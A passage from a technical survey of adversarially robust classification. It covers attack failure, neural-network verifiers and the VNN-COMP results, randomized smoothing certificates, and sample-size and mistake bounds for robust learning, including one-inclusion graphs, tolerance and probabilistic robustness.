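M(x) = c − max(x, 0) + 2·max(x − 0.5, 0),

the clean input is 0, and the adversary may present any x from −1 to 1. With c = 0.4, the network misclassifies every input between 0.4 and 0.6. PGD with small steps finds these inputs if it starts above 0, because the slope leads it towards 0.5. Below 0 the margin is constant and its gradient is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. It therefore fails from half of all starting points.

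### Complete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that a classifier is right on all of U(x) or returns a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong. The leading tools combine bounds on the network's output with a search that splits the problem into cases. With c = 0.6, the network above is right everywhere, and a verifier can prove this in three steps.

1. Bound each hidden unit separately. The first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. This proves nothing, because the two extremes cannot occur at the same input.
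2. Replace the units by straight lines. Between −1 and 1, max(x, 0) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(x − 0.5, 0) is at least a(x − 0.5) for any slope a from 0 to 1. With a = 1/4 the terms in x cancel, and the margin is at least −0.15. The best slope depends on the network, so the verifier searches for it by gradient ascent.
3. Split on the sign of x. For x below 0, both units are zero and the margin is 0.6. For x above 0, the first unit equals x, and the slope a = 1/2 gives a margin of at least 0.1. Both cases are positive, which completes the proof.

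Verification is computationally hard in general, and the search may have to check up to 2^n cases when n units are undecided. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) note in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that deterministic methods scale poorly to large models.

An annual competition compares the tools on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In July 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN follows the three steps above and computes the bounds on a graphics processor.

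A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organizers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The ranking therefore shows which tool solved most, but not what share of the problems any tool could solve.

The time limits show that verifiers are far from being practical attack oracles. Each benchmark has a total limit of six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes per problem if there are 100. At that rate, one pass of CycleRobust over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images could take 125 days on one machine. A verifier that runs out of time also returns a third answer, "unknown", which CycleRobust has no rule for handling.

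Even a finished proof may not account for rounding errors. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers evaluate networks with finite precision, so an input close to the decision boundary can get different labels from different software. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, the perturbation must satisfy the limits exactly. If the reference software confirms the wrong output only to within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof.

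### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the search by certifying a different classifier. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to x + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p(x) be the probability of that label. If p(x) exceeds 1/2, then g gives the same label to every input within Euclidean distance

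R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x))

of x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019.

The formula follows from a limit on how quickly the vote can change. Whatever f is, moving x to x′ lowers Φ⁻¹ of the label's probability by at most ‖x′ − x‖/σ. The label therefore keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖x′ − x‖/σ ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as the distance is less than R. A halfspace loses probability at exactly this rate when the input moves straight towards its boundary, so no larger radius is valid for every f.

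In practice, we estimate p(x) from randomly perturbed copies of the image and use a lower confidence bound in the formula. With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.91, which is the largest possible for any image with that many copies at this noise level and confidence.

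A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The table gives percentages from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), where the radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values and the noise is Laplace or uniform instead of Gaussian.

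| Data and method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise, ordinary training | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace noise, trained on noisy images | 60.4 | 38.8 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise, trained on noisy images | 69.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace-bridged smoothing | 84.3 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, Laplace noise, trained on noisy images | 42.8 | 39.5 | 22.8 | 10.4 |

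An ordinarily trained network does no better than guessing among ten classes, because the noise ruins its predictions. The Laplace-bridged figures are much higher than the others, but the method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation. These figures are estimates rather than guarantees unless the certificate also accounts for the approximation error.

The figures are also not comparable with accuracy under the usual attack on CIFAR-10, which can change each of the 3,072 pixel values by up to 8/255. Changing all of them by that much gives a total change of 96, far beyond a radius of 3. The corners of the box of allowed changes are 1.74 from the clean image in Euclidean distance, so a Gaussian certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole box.

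A larger noise level σ allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognize. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, no image can get a radius above 0.95. Sun and colleagues let σ vary from image to image. The guarantee for an image x then holds only if σ is constant throughout the certified region, because otherwise a different smoothed classifier may label the perturbed image x′. They therefore train a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, certify its choice, and use the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at Euclidean radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, relative to earlier methods with variable noise. Prediction took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

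### Learning from an attacker that can miss

Smoothing requires a developer to know the perturbation set, because the noise distribution depends on it. When the set is unknown and no verifier is available, the learner may have only an imperfect attacker A, such as PGD. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2021 what it can still learn. The error of a classifier h against A is

err_A(h) = Pr[ h(A(h, (x, y))) ≠ y ],

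where A(h, (x, y)) is the perturbation that A returns when it attacks h on the example. The probability covers both the random example and any randomness in the attack.

Their algorithm runs a conservative online learner with mistake bound L = lit(H) and uses each training example only once. It keeps the classifier that withstands enough consecutive attacks.

1. Start with the online learner's initial classifier.
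2. Let A attack the current classifier on the next example.
3. If the attack succeeds, give the perturbation and its correct label to the online learner, take the updated classifier, and restart the count of survived attacks at zero.
4. If the attack fails, add one to the count. Stop when it reaches k = ln((L + 1)/δ)/ε, rounded up.

A classifier with an error above ε against A survives k fresh attacks with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which is at most δ/(L + 1). The online learner produces at most L + 1 classifiers, so the probability that any bad one survives is at most δ. Each classifier faces at most k attacks, and the total number of examples and attacks is at most (L + 1)k, which is of order

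lit(H)·log(lit(H)/δ)/ε.

For the 1,024 thresholds with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, k is 540, and 5,940 examples are enough. CycleRobust needs only about 3,400 examples but may make about 37,000 attacks.

The mistake bound holds only if some member of H labels every returned perturbation correctly. Montasser and colleagues state their theorem under the weaker condition that H contains a member that A never fools, but their proof assumes a member with zero robust error. The difference matters because A may attack other classifiers with perturbations that it would not use against the member it never fools, and that member may mislabel them.

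A classifier trained against one attacker may still fail against a stronger one. Suppose the four training inputs from the CycleRobust example are equally likely: 200 and 683 with label 0, and 716 and 900 with label 1. The adversary can move an input 16 steps in either direction, but the attacker used in training only moves it 16 steps up. The learner starts with h_512, which fails on 699, a perturbation of 683. It moves to h_862, which fails on 732, a perturbation of 716, and then to h_716, which withstands every attack from the training attacker. But moving 716 down 16 steps gives 700, which h_716 labels 0. So h_716 has zero error against the training attacker but a robust error of 1/4.

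The survivor method can at least turn any new attack into a defence against that attack without changing the algorithm. The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not learn or adapt over time. The argument behind RLUA does not work with an imperfect attacker, so it is still an open question whether a sample size based on the VC dimension is possible.

### Learning while under attack

A classifier that stays under the developer's control can keep learning after deployment. In another model from the 2021 paper, a clean example (x, y) is drawn from D in each round, and an attacker who knows the current classifier presents some z in U(x). The learner, which does not know U, sees only z, predicts a label and then finds out y. The aim is to limit the total number of successful attacks over an unlimited number of rounds.

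If some member of H has zero robust error, at most lit(H) attacks succeed against an optimal online learner, for the same reason that CycleRobust makes at most lit(H) updates. For the 1,024 thresholds, that limit is ten. The bound holds even if the attacker is imperfect, changes its methods or invents new kinds of perturbation, provided the robust member withstands them all.

The bound does not determine when those attacks happen, so the tenth may come after years without one. It also holds only if the developer discovers the true label after each successful attack and updates the classifier before the next. This is plausible for spam filtering in the cloud, where users report what the filter missed, but not for a single irreversible decision.

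Montasser and colleagues prove the lower bound using the same hidden-threshold perturbation maps as in the lower bound on oracle queries. If H contains k thresholds, some attacker succeeds at least ½·log₂(k − 1) times, even if the learner fully knows D. For the 1,024 thresholds, this gives five successful attacks, half the upper bound. For general classes, the lower bound is only of order log log lit(H), as it is for oracle queries.

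An attacker that remembers earlier rounds can close most of this gap. Let h* be a member of H that agrees with every label on a random path down the deepest mistake tree for H. The data consist of two equally likely clean examples, one of each label, and the attacker may replace each with any input to which h* gives the same label. In each round the attacker considers the next point on the path. With probability 1/2, the clean example has that point's label and the attacker can present the point. Otherwise it presents a harmless input whose label the learner already knows. The next label on a random path is equally likely to be either one, so the learner gets a presented point wrong half the time. The attacker reserves the top two levels of the tree for the harmless inputs, so it succeeds (lit(H) − 2)/4 times on average, which is within a constant factor of the upper bound for large lit(H).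 The formal definition in the 2021 paper lets the attacker react only to the current classifier and example, so this argument does not settle the question as Montasser and colleagues posed it.

### When the adversary also chooses the clean data

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) does not assume random data, but the learner knows U. In each round, the adversary presents z and the learner predicts a label. The adversary then reveals a clean example (x, y) with z in U(x), and the learner makes a mistake if its prediction differs from y. In the realizable case, some member of H has no robust error on any revealed example.

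The optimal number of mistakes depends on a modified mistake tree, called a U-adversarial Littlestone tree. Each branching point holds a pair of clean inputs (x⁰, x¹) that share at least one perturbation. The branch for label 0 represents the example (x⁰, 0), and the branch for label 1 represents (x¹, 1). H shatters the tree if, for every path from the root, some member of H is robustly correct on all the examples along that path. The U-adversarial Littlestone dimension L_U(H) is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters.

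For the 1,024 thresholds with r = 16, one such tree of depth 2 is the following.

```
                    (496, 528)
                 both can become 512
                 0 /            \ 1
                  /              \
         (752, 784)              (240, 272)
    both can become 768      both can become 256
        0 /    \ 1               0 /    \ 1
       h_800  h_600             h_400  h_200
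```

The path with labels 0 and then 1 stands for the examples (496, 0) and (784, 1). The adversary can move 496 up to 512 and 784 down to 768, and h_600 labels both correctly.

As with an ordinary mistake tree, the adversary can force one mistake per level. At the root it presents 512, then reveals (496, 0) if the learner predicts 1 and (528, 1) if the learner predicts 0.

To show that no more mistakes are necessary, Ashkezari first considers an easier game in which the learner sees both candidates, x⁰ and x¹, and must say which is real. The learner keeps the members of H that are robustly correct on everything revealed so far. For each candidate, it finds the set of these members that would remain if that candidate were real, and it picks the candidate whose set has the larger dimension. If a mistake left the dimension unchanged, both sets would shatter trees of depth equal to that dimension.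 Joining these trees under the pair (x⁰, x¹) would give a deeper tree than the dimension allows, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

In the original game the learner sees only z, which may have come from any of many clean inputs. The learner uses its strategy for the easier game to compare every candidate input with label 0 against every candidate with label 1, and predicts a label if one candidate with that label wins all its comparisons. If the prediction is wrong, the real input must have lost a comparison to some candidate with the other label. That pair is a round of the easier game in which the strategy was wrong, and the strategy can be wrong at most L_U(H) times. The optimal number of mistakes is therefore exactly L_U(H), and Ashkezari proves the same for any number of labels.

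L_U(H) is never larger than lit(H), because replacing each pair of inputs with a perturbation they share gives an ordinary mistake tree. It can be much smaller. In the earlier case where H contains every classifier on an infinite set and the adversary can replace any input with any other, lit(H) is infinite but L_U(H) is 1.

For thresholds, however, knowing the map hardly helps. To split the candidates at an input z, the adversary uses the pair z − 16 and z + 16, which leaves the same thresholds on each side as an ordinary mistake at z. It cannot do this near the ends of the range, where one of the two inputs does not exist, and the dimension falls from 10 to 9. The real line has no ends, and L_U(H) is infinite for every radius. These thresholds are easy to learn from random examples when the map is known, so the adversary's choice of clean data is what makes the problem impossible.

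If no member of H is robust on every example, the learner's regret is its number of mistakes minus the number of robust errors of the best member. Ashkezari proves that the optimal expected regret over T rounds is at most of order

√( T·L_U(H)·log T )

and that every learner can be forced to a regret of order √(T·L_U(H)). The upper bound comes from simulating many copies of the realizable learner. Each copy updates only in its own set of at most L_U(H) rounds. One of the copies updates exactly where it should have, and a standard method for combining expert advice does almost as well as that copy.

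### A known family of possible maps

A learner may know only that the true map U* belongs to a finite family G. Ashkezari runs one copy of the realizable learner for each map in G and combines their predictions. If L* is the largest U-adversarial dimension in the family, the expected number of mistakes is at most

L* + O( √(L*·log|G|) + log|G| ).

This is useless if a single map in G has infinite dimension, so he also gives a bound that depends only on the true map. The learner follows the majority of the copies and discards every copy that errs. When none are left, it restores them all and begins a new phase. Each mistake of the majority removes at least half the remaining copies, which limits a phase to log₂|G| + 1 mistakes. The copy for U* errs at most L_{U*}(H) times, so there are at most L_{U*}(H) + 1 phases, and the total is at most

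(L_{U*}(H) + 1)·(log₂|G| + 1).

Ashkezari's own formula omits the final + 1 and would give zero mistakes for a family of one map.

These bounds help only when the map makes learning easier. They don't help with the 1,024 thresholds, where an ordinary online learner makes at most ten mistakes without any information about U. But suppose H contains every classifier on an infinite set, and the true map divides the inputs into five blocks and allows any change within a block. A learner given the blocks makes at most five mistakes. A learner given only a list of 1,000 possible divisions makes at most 65, and without any information about the map there is no finite bound.

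Lechner, Pathak and Urner had studied such partial knowledge for random data in 2023, in *Adversarially robust learning with uncertain perturbation sets*. They showed that it can make some classes of infinite Littlestone dimension learnable with a perfect attack oracle, which is impossible when the map is completely unknown. A finite family gives a simple case. The learner trains one bagged vote for each map in G, then uses the oracle to attack every vote on a fresh set of examples and keeps the vote with the fewest failures. The vote for U* has low robust error, so a sample of order

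(d + log(|G|/δ))/ε

is enough in the realizable setting. The number of attacks is finite even for thresholds on the real line, but it grows in proportion to the size of the family.

### Competing with a robust benchmark

The Littlestone dimension can also disappear from the bounds if the learner competes with a weaker opponent. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, consider an adversary that chooses every input x_t and label y_t, and compare the learner's ordinary mistakes with

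OPT_γ = min over h in H of Σ_t max over z within γ of x_t of 1[ h(z) ≠ y_t ].

The learner has to be right only at each input itself, while the competitor has to be right throughout the ball of radius γ around it.

The algorithm first chooses a finite set C of centres such that every input lies within γ of one of them. It lists every way in which members of H can label the centres and starts with equal weights on these labellings. For each input it looks up a nearby centre, draws a labelling at random according to the weights, and predicts that labelling's label for the centre. It then lowers the weights of the labellings that were wrong. A member of H that is right on the whole ball around x_t is also right at the centre, so the best labelling makes at most OPT_γ mistakes. Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings, and the expected number of mistakes is at most

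OPT_γ + √( T·d·log(e|C|/d) ).

For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 with γ = 0.01, fifty centres are enough, and thresholds can label them in 51 ways. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best threshold's number of robust mistakes at radius 0.01 by at most 140. If regret is measured against the best threshold's ordinary mistakes instead, no learner can guarantee that it grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds.

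This also limits attacks on a deployed classifier. If the adversary can move each clean input by up to 0.05 before the learner sees it, every point within 0.01 of the altered input is within 0.06 of the clean one. The expected number of successful attacks is then at most 140 more than the number of rounds in which the best threshold makes a robust error at radius 0.06. Because the benchmark uses this slightly larger radius, the bound doesn't require a finite Littlestone dimension.

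In p dimensions, the logarithm of the number of centres grows in proportion to p·log(1/γ), and there are classes for which no learner can avoid this factor. Halfspaces allow a better bound. If the inputs have length at most B, the regret is at most

√( T·p·log(1 + 2B/γ) ).

When data in p dimensions have a margin γ, an earlier result bounds the number of mistakes by order p·log(B/γ), while the Perceptron's bound is (B/γ)². For B = 1 and γ = 0.01, the Perceptron's bound guarantees at most 10,000 mistakes. The quantity p·ln(1 + 2B/γ), which has the same order as the earlier bound, is about 106 in 20 dimensions but about 16,000 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, so the Perceptron's guarantee can be better for images.

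Another benchmark in the 2025 paper replaces the worst perturbation with Gaussian noise. A round counts as an error for h if h correctly labels at most a fraction (1 + ε)/2 of the noisy copies of x_t. For halfspaces through the origin, this amounts to requiring a margin of γ = σ·Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/2), the radius that randomized smoothing certifies for that fraction of votes.

The algorithm for general classes is impractical in high dimensions. In a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1, γ = 0.01 requires at least 10^40 centres. Montasser and colleagues leave efficient versions to future work.

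## Sample sizes for a particular class and perturbation map

The bagging bound of order d/ε holds even for the worst perturbation map. For a particular map, far fewer examples may be enough, even when the VC dimension d is infinite. For instance, one example is enough when H contains every classifier and the adversary can replace any input with any other.

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a more natural case. The inputs are infinitely long lists of numbers, and H contains every halfspace through the origin, so d is infinite. The adversary can set every number after the first p to any value. The learner then has to compete only with halfspaces that use just the first p numbers, and their VC dimension is p. It can delete the rest of each list and learn an ordinary halfspace in p dimensions. The adversary's power reduces the number of examples needed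 because the learner has fewer classifiers to compete with, but it may also raise the lowest robust error in H, since the deleted numbers may be the informative ones.

### The global one-inclusion graph

To measure the difficulty of each pair of H and U, Montasser and colleagues extended a graph that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994. The vertices of the original graph are the labellings that H can give to n fixed inputs, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at one input. On the inputs 100, 200 and 300, for example, thresholds give the labellings 000, 001, 011 and 111, which form a path. If a learner is given every label but one, and H allows both values for the missing label, an edge joins the two possible labellings. Giving every edge a direction therefore defines a predictor, which chooses the labelling that the edge points to and errs when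 the edge points away from the true one. Some choice of directions gives every vertex at most d outgoing edges, so the resulting predictor has expected error at most d/n.

This fails against an adversary because the learner receives a perturbation z instead of the clean test input. Two perturbations of the same input produce two different graphs, whose orientations may give different labels, and one wrong label is enough for a robust error.

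The global one-inclusion graph avoids this by including all possible clean data from the start. Each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples on which some member of H makes no robust errors. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. Each such z gives a separate edge, labelled z.

For intervals on the numbers from 1 to 1,024 with r = 16, part of the graph for n = 2 involves the inputs 240 and 272, which share only the perturbation 256, and the inputs 752 and 784, which share only 768.

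```
{(240,0), (752,0)} ---- 768 ---> {(240,0), (784,1)}
        ^                                |
        |                                |
       256                              256
        |                                |
        |                                v
{(272,1), (752,0)} <--- 768 ---- {(272,1), (784,1)}
```

Suppose the training example is (240, 0) and the test input is 768. The clean test example may be (752, 0) or (784, 1). The top edge points to the dataset with (784, 1), so the learner predicts 1.

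In the full graph, z may have many possible clean versions. The learner lists every example (x, y) that could have produced z and that some member of H can fit robustly together with the training data. Adding any one of these examples to the training data gives a vertex. If all the edges for z at some vertex point towards it, the learner predicts the label of the example added there. Otherwise, it predicts 1. Ashkezari's online learner compares candidates in the same way. If the prediction at z is wrong, at least one edge for z must point away from the true dataset.

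The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge. It counts examples rather than edges because an example with several bad perturbations is still only one robust error. If no dataset has an adversarial out-degree above k, the learner's expected robust error with n − 1 training examples is at most k/n.

In the drawing, every dataset has an out-degree of 1. No orientation gives a lower maximum, because each of the four edges must leave one of the four datasets. Adding the pair (496, 0) and (528, 1), which share the perturbation 512, gives eight combinations. Intervals can fit all of them except the one labeled 1, 0, 1 from left to right. The remaining seven datasets have nine edges between them, so some dataset must have at least two outgoing edges.

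For thresholds, the edges can always be directed so that at most one example in each dataset has outgoing edges. Each edge points towards the dataset in which the differing example has label 1, so only an example (x, 0) can have an outgoing edge. Its replacement (x′, 1) shares a perturbation with it, so x′ is at most x + 32. If another negative example lies at x or above, no threshold is robustly correct on both that example and (x′, 1). Therefore, only the largest negative example can have outgoing edges. When the training data contain both labels, the resulting predictor is the smallest threshold with no robust error on them. Its expected robust error with m examples is at most 1/(m + 1), so 99 examples are enough for 1%, compared with about 6,000 in the bound for binomial bagging.

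### An optimal learner and the limits of local ones

The learner of Montasser and colleagues uses an orientation that minimizes the largest adversarial out-degree. Given 2n − 1 examples, its worst expected robust error over all realizable distributions is at most four times what any other learner can guarantee with n examples.

The proof turns an arbitrary learner A into an orientation. It trains A on n random draws from a dataset of 2n examples. If A has probability below 1/2 of making a robust error on an example when the draws miss it, the proof points all of that example's edges inwards. This rule never points an edge in both directions. Two datasets joined by an edge differ in only one example, so when the draws miss that example, A receives the same training data from either dataset. Whatever label A then gives to z is wrong for one of them, so the two error probabilities can't both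 be below 1/2. An example therefore has an outgoing edge only if A makes a robust error on it at least half the time when the draws miss it. The number of such examples is at most 8n times A's worst expected robust error, and dividing by 2n gives the factor of four.

The graph has a vertex for every dataset that H can fit robustly, and there are usually infinitely many such datasets. The learner therefore shows what is possible but is not a practical algorithm.

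It also uses the map U in a way that most robust learners do not. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it has full access to H but can access U only through the perturbation sets of its training inputs. Adversarial training and the 2019 boosting learner are local, but randomized smoothing is not, because it also perturbs the test input.

For some classes, every local learner fails while a learner that knows U needs no training data. In the proof, the inputs form infinitely many groups of three points. Every member of H labels the first point of each group 1 and the second 0, but H contains every possible labelling of the third points. A coin flip for each group decides whether the adversary can move the first point or the second to the third. Once the flips are fixed, a learner that knows U gives each third point the label of the point that the adversary can move to it.

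A local learner receives the result of the flip only for groups in its sample. If the data are uniform over the first and second points of 3m groups, a sample of m examples misses at least two thirds of the groups. In a missed group, the learner's label for the third point is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong label causes a robust error on one of the two clean points. The expected robust error is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6 for every sample size m.

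This class must have infinite VC dimension, because bagging is also a local learner and succeeds whenever d is finite. Bagging is local because it uses U only when it runs RERM on training examples. With N groups instead of infinitely many, d is N, and a local learner needs more than N/3 examples to get its error below 1/6 for every outcome of the flips.

### One number for each pair

Montasser and colleagues summarize the graph with a dimension D_U(H), the largest n for which the graph on datasets of size n has a finite subgraph where every way of directing the edges leaves some vertex with an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. For thresholds with r = 16, the smallest achievable maximum out-degree is 1, so D_U(H) = 3. For intervals it is 2, so D_U(H) = 6. Directing every edge towards label 0 achieves this maximum of 2, because only the leftmost and rightmost positive examples can then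 have outgoing edges.

The dimension D_U(H) can be finite when d is infinite. With the all-powerful adversary, D_U(H) is 1 because no dataset of two or more examples has any edges. For halfspaces with p protected numbers, D_U(H) is at most 3p.

A pair is robustly learnable exactly when D_U(H) is finite. In the realizable setting, the number of examples it needs lies between order D_U(H)/ε and

O( (D_U(H)/ε)·log²(D_U(H)/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε ).

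In the agnostic setting, the upper bound has ε² in place of ε outside the logarithm. The lower bound comes from a lemma that requires D_U(H) to be at least 4. Some such condition is necessary, because one example is enough for every ε when the adversary is all-powerful.

In 2022 the best general upper bound on D_U(H) was, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of d·d* and the VC dimension v of the robust loss class. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D_U(H) is at most of order d for every perturbation map, and Montasser proved this in 2026 using the analysis of bagging. The leave-one-out lemma of Hanneke and Shaeiri gives an explicit constant. The two datasets joined by an edge share n − 1 examples, so we can train the binomial-bagging vote on those examples and direct the edge towards the dataset whose label for z agrees with the vote. By the lemma, the adversarial out-degree is then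 at most 60d, so D_U(H) is at most 180d.

There is still no tight, simpler characterization for each pair. Montasser and colleagues proposed the full-degree dimension, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has an edge at every example of every dataset. Its definition doesn't use orientations, and without an adversary it equals the VC dimension. They conjectured that it determines the sample size up to factors that depend only on ε and δ, and Hanneke and Shaeiri list the conjecture as an open problem.

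An older candidate counts only cubes, such as the square in the drawing, where H can fit every combination of labels for a fixed list of pairs. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that this count can stay bounded while D_U(H) grows without limit. A graph can have an edge at every example of every dataset without being a cube, and two dimensions for learning with many labels differ in a similar way. The bound of order d does not settle the conjecture, because d may also grow.

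### Competing with a slightly larger radius

Developers rarely know exactly which radius separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore relaxed the benchmark. The adversary has radius r, but the learner competes with the classifier that is best at radius (1 + γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance:

R_r(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of R_(1+γ)r(h) + ε.

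Here R_r is the robust error at radius r. For the 1,024 thresholds with equally likely inputs, r = 16 and γ = 1/4, the benchmark rises from 32/1,024 (3.1%) to 40/1,024 (3.9%).

Their first algorithm resembles what practitioners already do.

1. Replace each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around it.
2. Run an ordinary learner once on these points.
3. Label each test input z by the majority of the classifier's labels in the ball of radius γr around z.

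If z is within r of x, the small ball around z lies inside the large ball around x. In p-dimensional Euclidean space it fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of the large ball. If the classifier is wrong on less than a third of that fraction of the large ball, it is right on at least two thirds of every such small ball, and the majority is right at every perturbation of x. The ordinary learner only has to make its average error low enough. This takes

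O( ((d + log(1/δ))/ε) · (1 + 1/γ)^p )

examples when some member of H has zero robust error at the larger radius. With γ = 0.1, the last factor is 121 in two dimensions but about 10^3,199 for a CIFAR-sized image. A second algorithm, based on compression, replaces this factor with one of order p·log(1 + 1/γ) and also handles the agnostic setting.

The first algorithm needs the gap between the two radii. Suppose the data consist of the inputs −1 and 1 with opposite labels, and the adversary can move each by any distance less than 1. The only robust threshold is exactly 0, and random perturbations have probability zero of landing there. The lower bound of order log k on calls to an ordinary learner does not apply to tolerant learning, because it relies on isolated misclassified points, which smoothing removes.

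### Nearly proper learners

In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) reduced the method to one run of RERM at the larger radius, followed by smoothing. For example, on the classifiers with private errors, where RERM alone fails, it may return one that labels 101 wrongly but is right elsewhere near 100. With r = 16 and γ = 1/4, smoothing gives 101 the majority label among the nine inputs from 97 to 105. Eight of these are labeled correctly, so smoothing corrects the error.

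In general, the smoothed classifier can be wrong at a perturbation of x only if the original one is wrong on a substantial share of the large ball around x. A finite set of points in that ball, of size proportional to d(1 + 1/γ)^p, is enough to hit every error region of that size. For the analysis, each input therefore has only finitely many perturbations, and the bound on v with log k applies. The learner never has to find these points. It needs about

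( d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ) ) / ε

examples in the realizable setting, up to logarithmic factors. For the agnostic setting, a variant runs RERM on the points of a fine grid and gives each test input the label of its nearest grid point.

Both outputs are slightly altered members of H, which Ashtiani and colleagues call "almost proper". A fully proper learner, which must return a member of the class unchanged, can still fail for a class of VC dimension 1, whatever the tolerance. Enlarging the benchmark's ball doesn't help such a learner, because the private errors can all lie inside the smaller ball.

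For some classes, tolerance does make proper learning possible. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, studied regular classes, in which every input lies in a ball of inputs with the same label. This rules out errors at isolated points. A variant of RERM then learns properly for perturbation sets of any shape, with a number of examples of order

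d·p·log( pΔ/(εγδ) ) / ε²,

where Δ is the largest diameter of a perturbation set and γ is now the distance by which the reference sets extend beyond it.

Without tolerance, no proper learner can robustly learn even linear classifiers for some perturbation sets. The example uses all linear classifiers in the plane whose boundary passes within distance W of the origin, and a circle centered at the origin with radius slightly larger than W. Every such boundary cuts the circle, so every classifier gives label 1 to some part of it. The construction divides the circle into arcs and assigns each arc to the perturbation sets of m out of 3m base points, all with label 0. Every classifier therefore makes robust errors on at least m base points, and the usual argument against proper learners applies. These perturbation sets are scattered collections of arcs that no realistic attacker would have. When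 the perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius, RERM learns the same classifiers.

Bagging now has a smaller sample size bound than any of this work. As Montasser points out, its bound of order d/ε contains neither p nor γ, and it needs no tolerance. For a CIFAR-sized image and γ = 0.1, the factor p·ln(1 + 1/γ) alone is about 7,400. The tolerant learners are still simpler. They train one classifier, whereas bagging may need on the order of d* classifiers, and the result stays close to a member of H. But each prediction may require evaluating the classifier at many points around the test input, and the guarantee is weaker when robustness at the larger radius is much harder to achieve.

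### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

Besides weakening the benchmark, as tolerance does, a learner can weaken the loss. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey and colleagues require a classifier to be right on most perturbations instead of all. An example counts as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a share ρ of U(x), under a chosen probability distribution on U(x). They regard worst-case training as too conservative and aim for a better balance between robustness and accuracy.

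Proper learning can still fail here, even though a single private error no longer matters. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved this for every ρ in [0, 1) in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*. Their counterexample has VC dimension 1 and uses ordinary balls with the uniform distribution.

In a small version, the base point 100 has 33 perturbations, from 84 to 116, and ρ = 3/33. Every classifier mislabels 84, 85 and 86, which is exactly the permitted share. One private error raises the share to 4/33 and makes the example count as an error. The private errors therefore determine which examples count as errors, as in the worst-case problem. The common errors do not increase the VC dimension, because all the classifiers agree on them.

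The sudden jump in the loss at ρ is responsible. Raman and colleagues showed that ordinary minimization of the training loss works for every class of finite VC dimension if the loss changes gradually with the share of misclassified perturbations. For instance, the loss could be 0 up to a share of 5%, then rise steadily to 1 at 15%. If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the share, their Rademacher complexity argument bounds the excess loss at order L·√(d/m). The ramp from 5% to 15% has L = 10, so it may need about 100 times as many examples as the plain average over perturbations, for which L = 1. The guarantee weakens as the ramp gets steeper and no longer applies when the loss jumps.

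A low error of this kind is weak evidence that a classifier will withstand a deliberate attack. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 1, an image with a margin of 10 withstands practically every random perturbation, but an adversary can lower the margin by 96. Probabilistic robustness therefore suits noise and accidental changes better than deliberate attacks.

### Predicting numbers instead of labels

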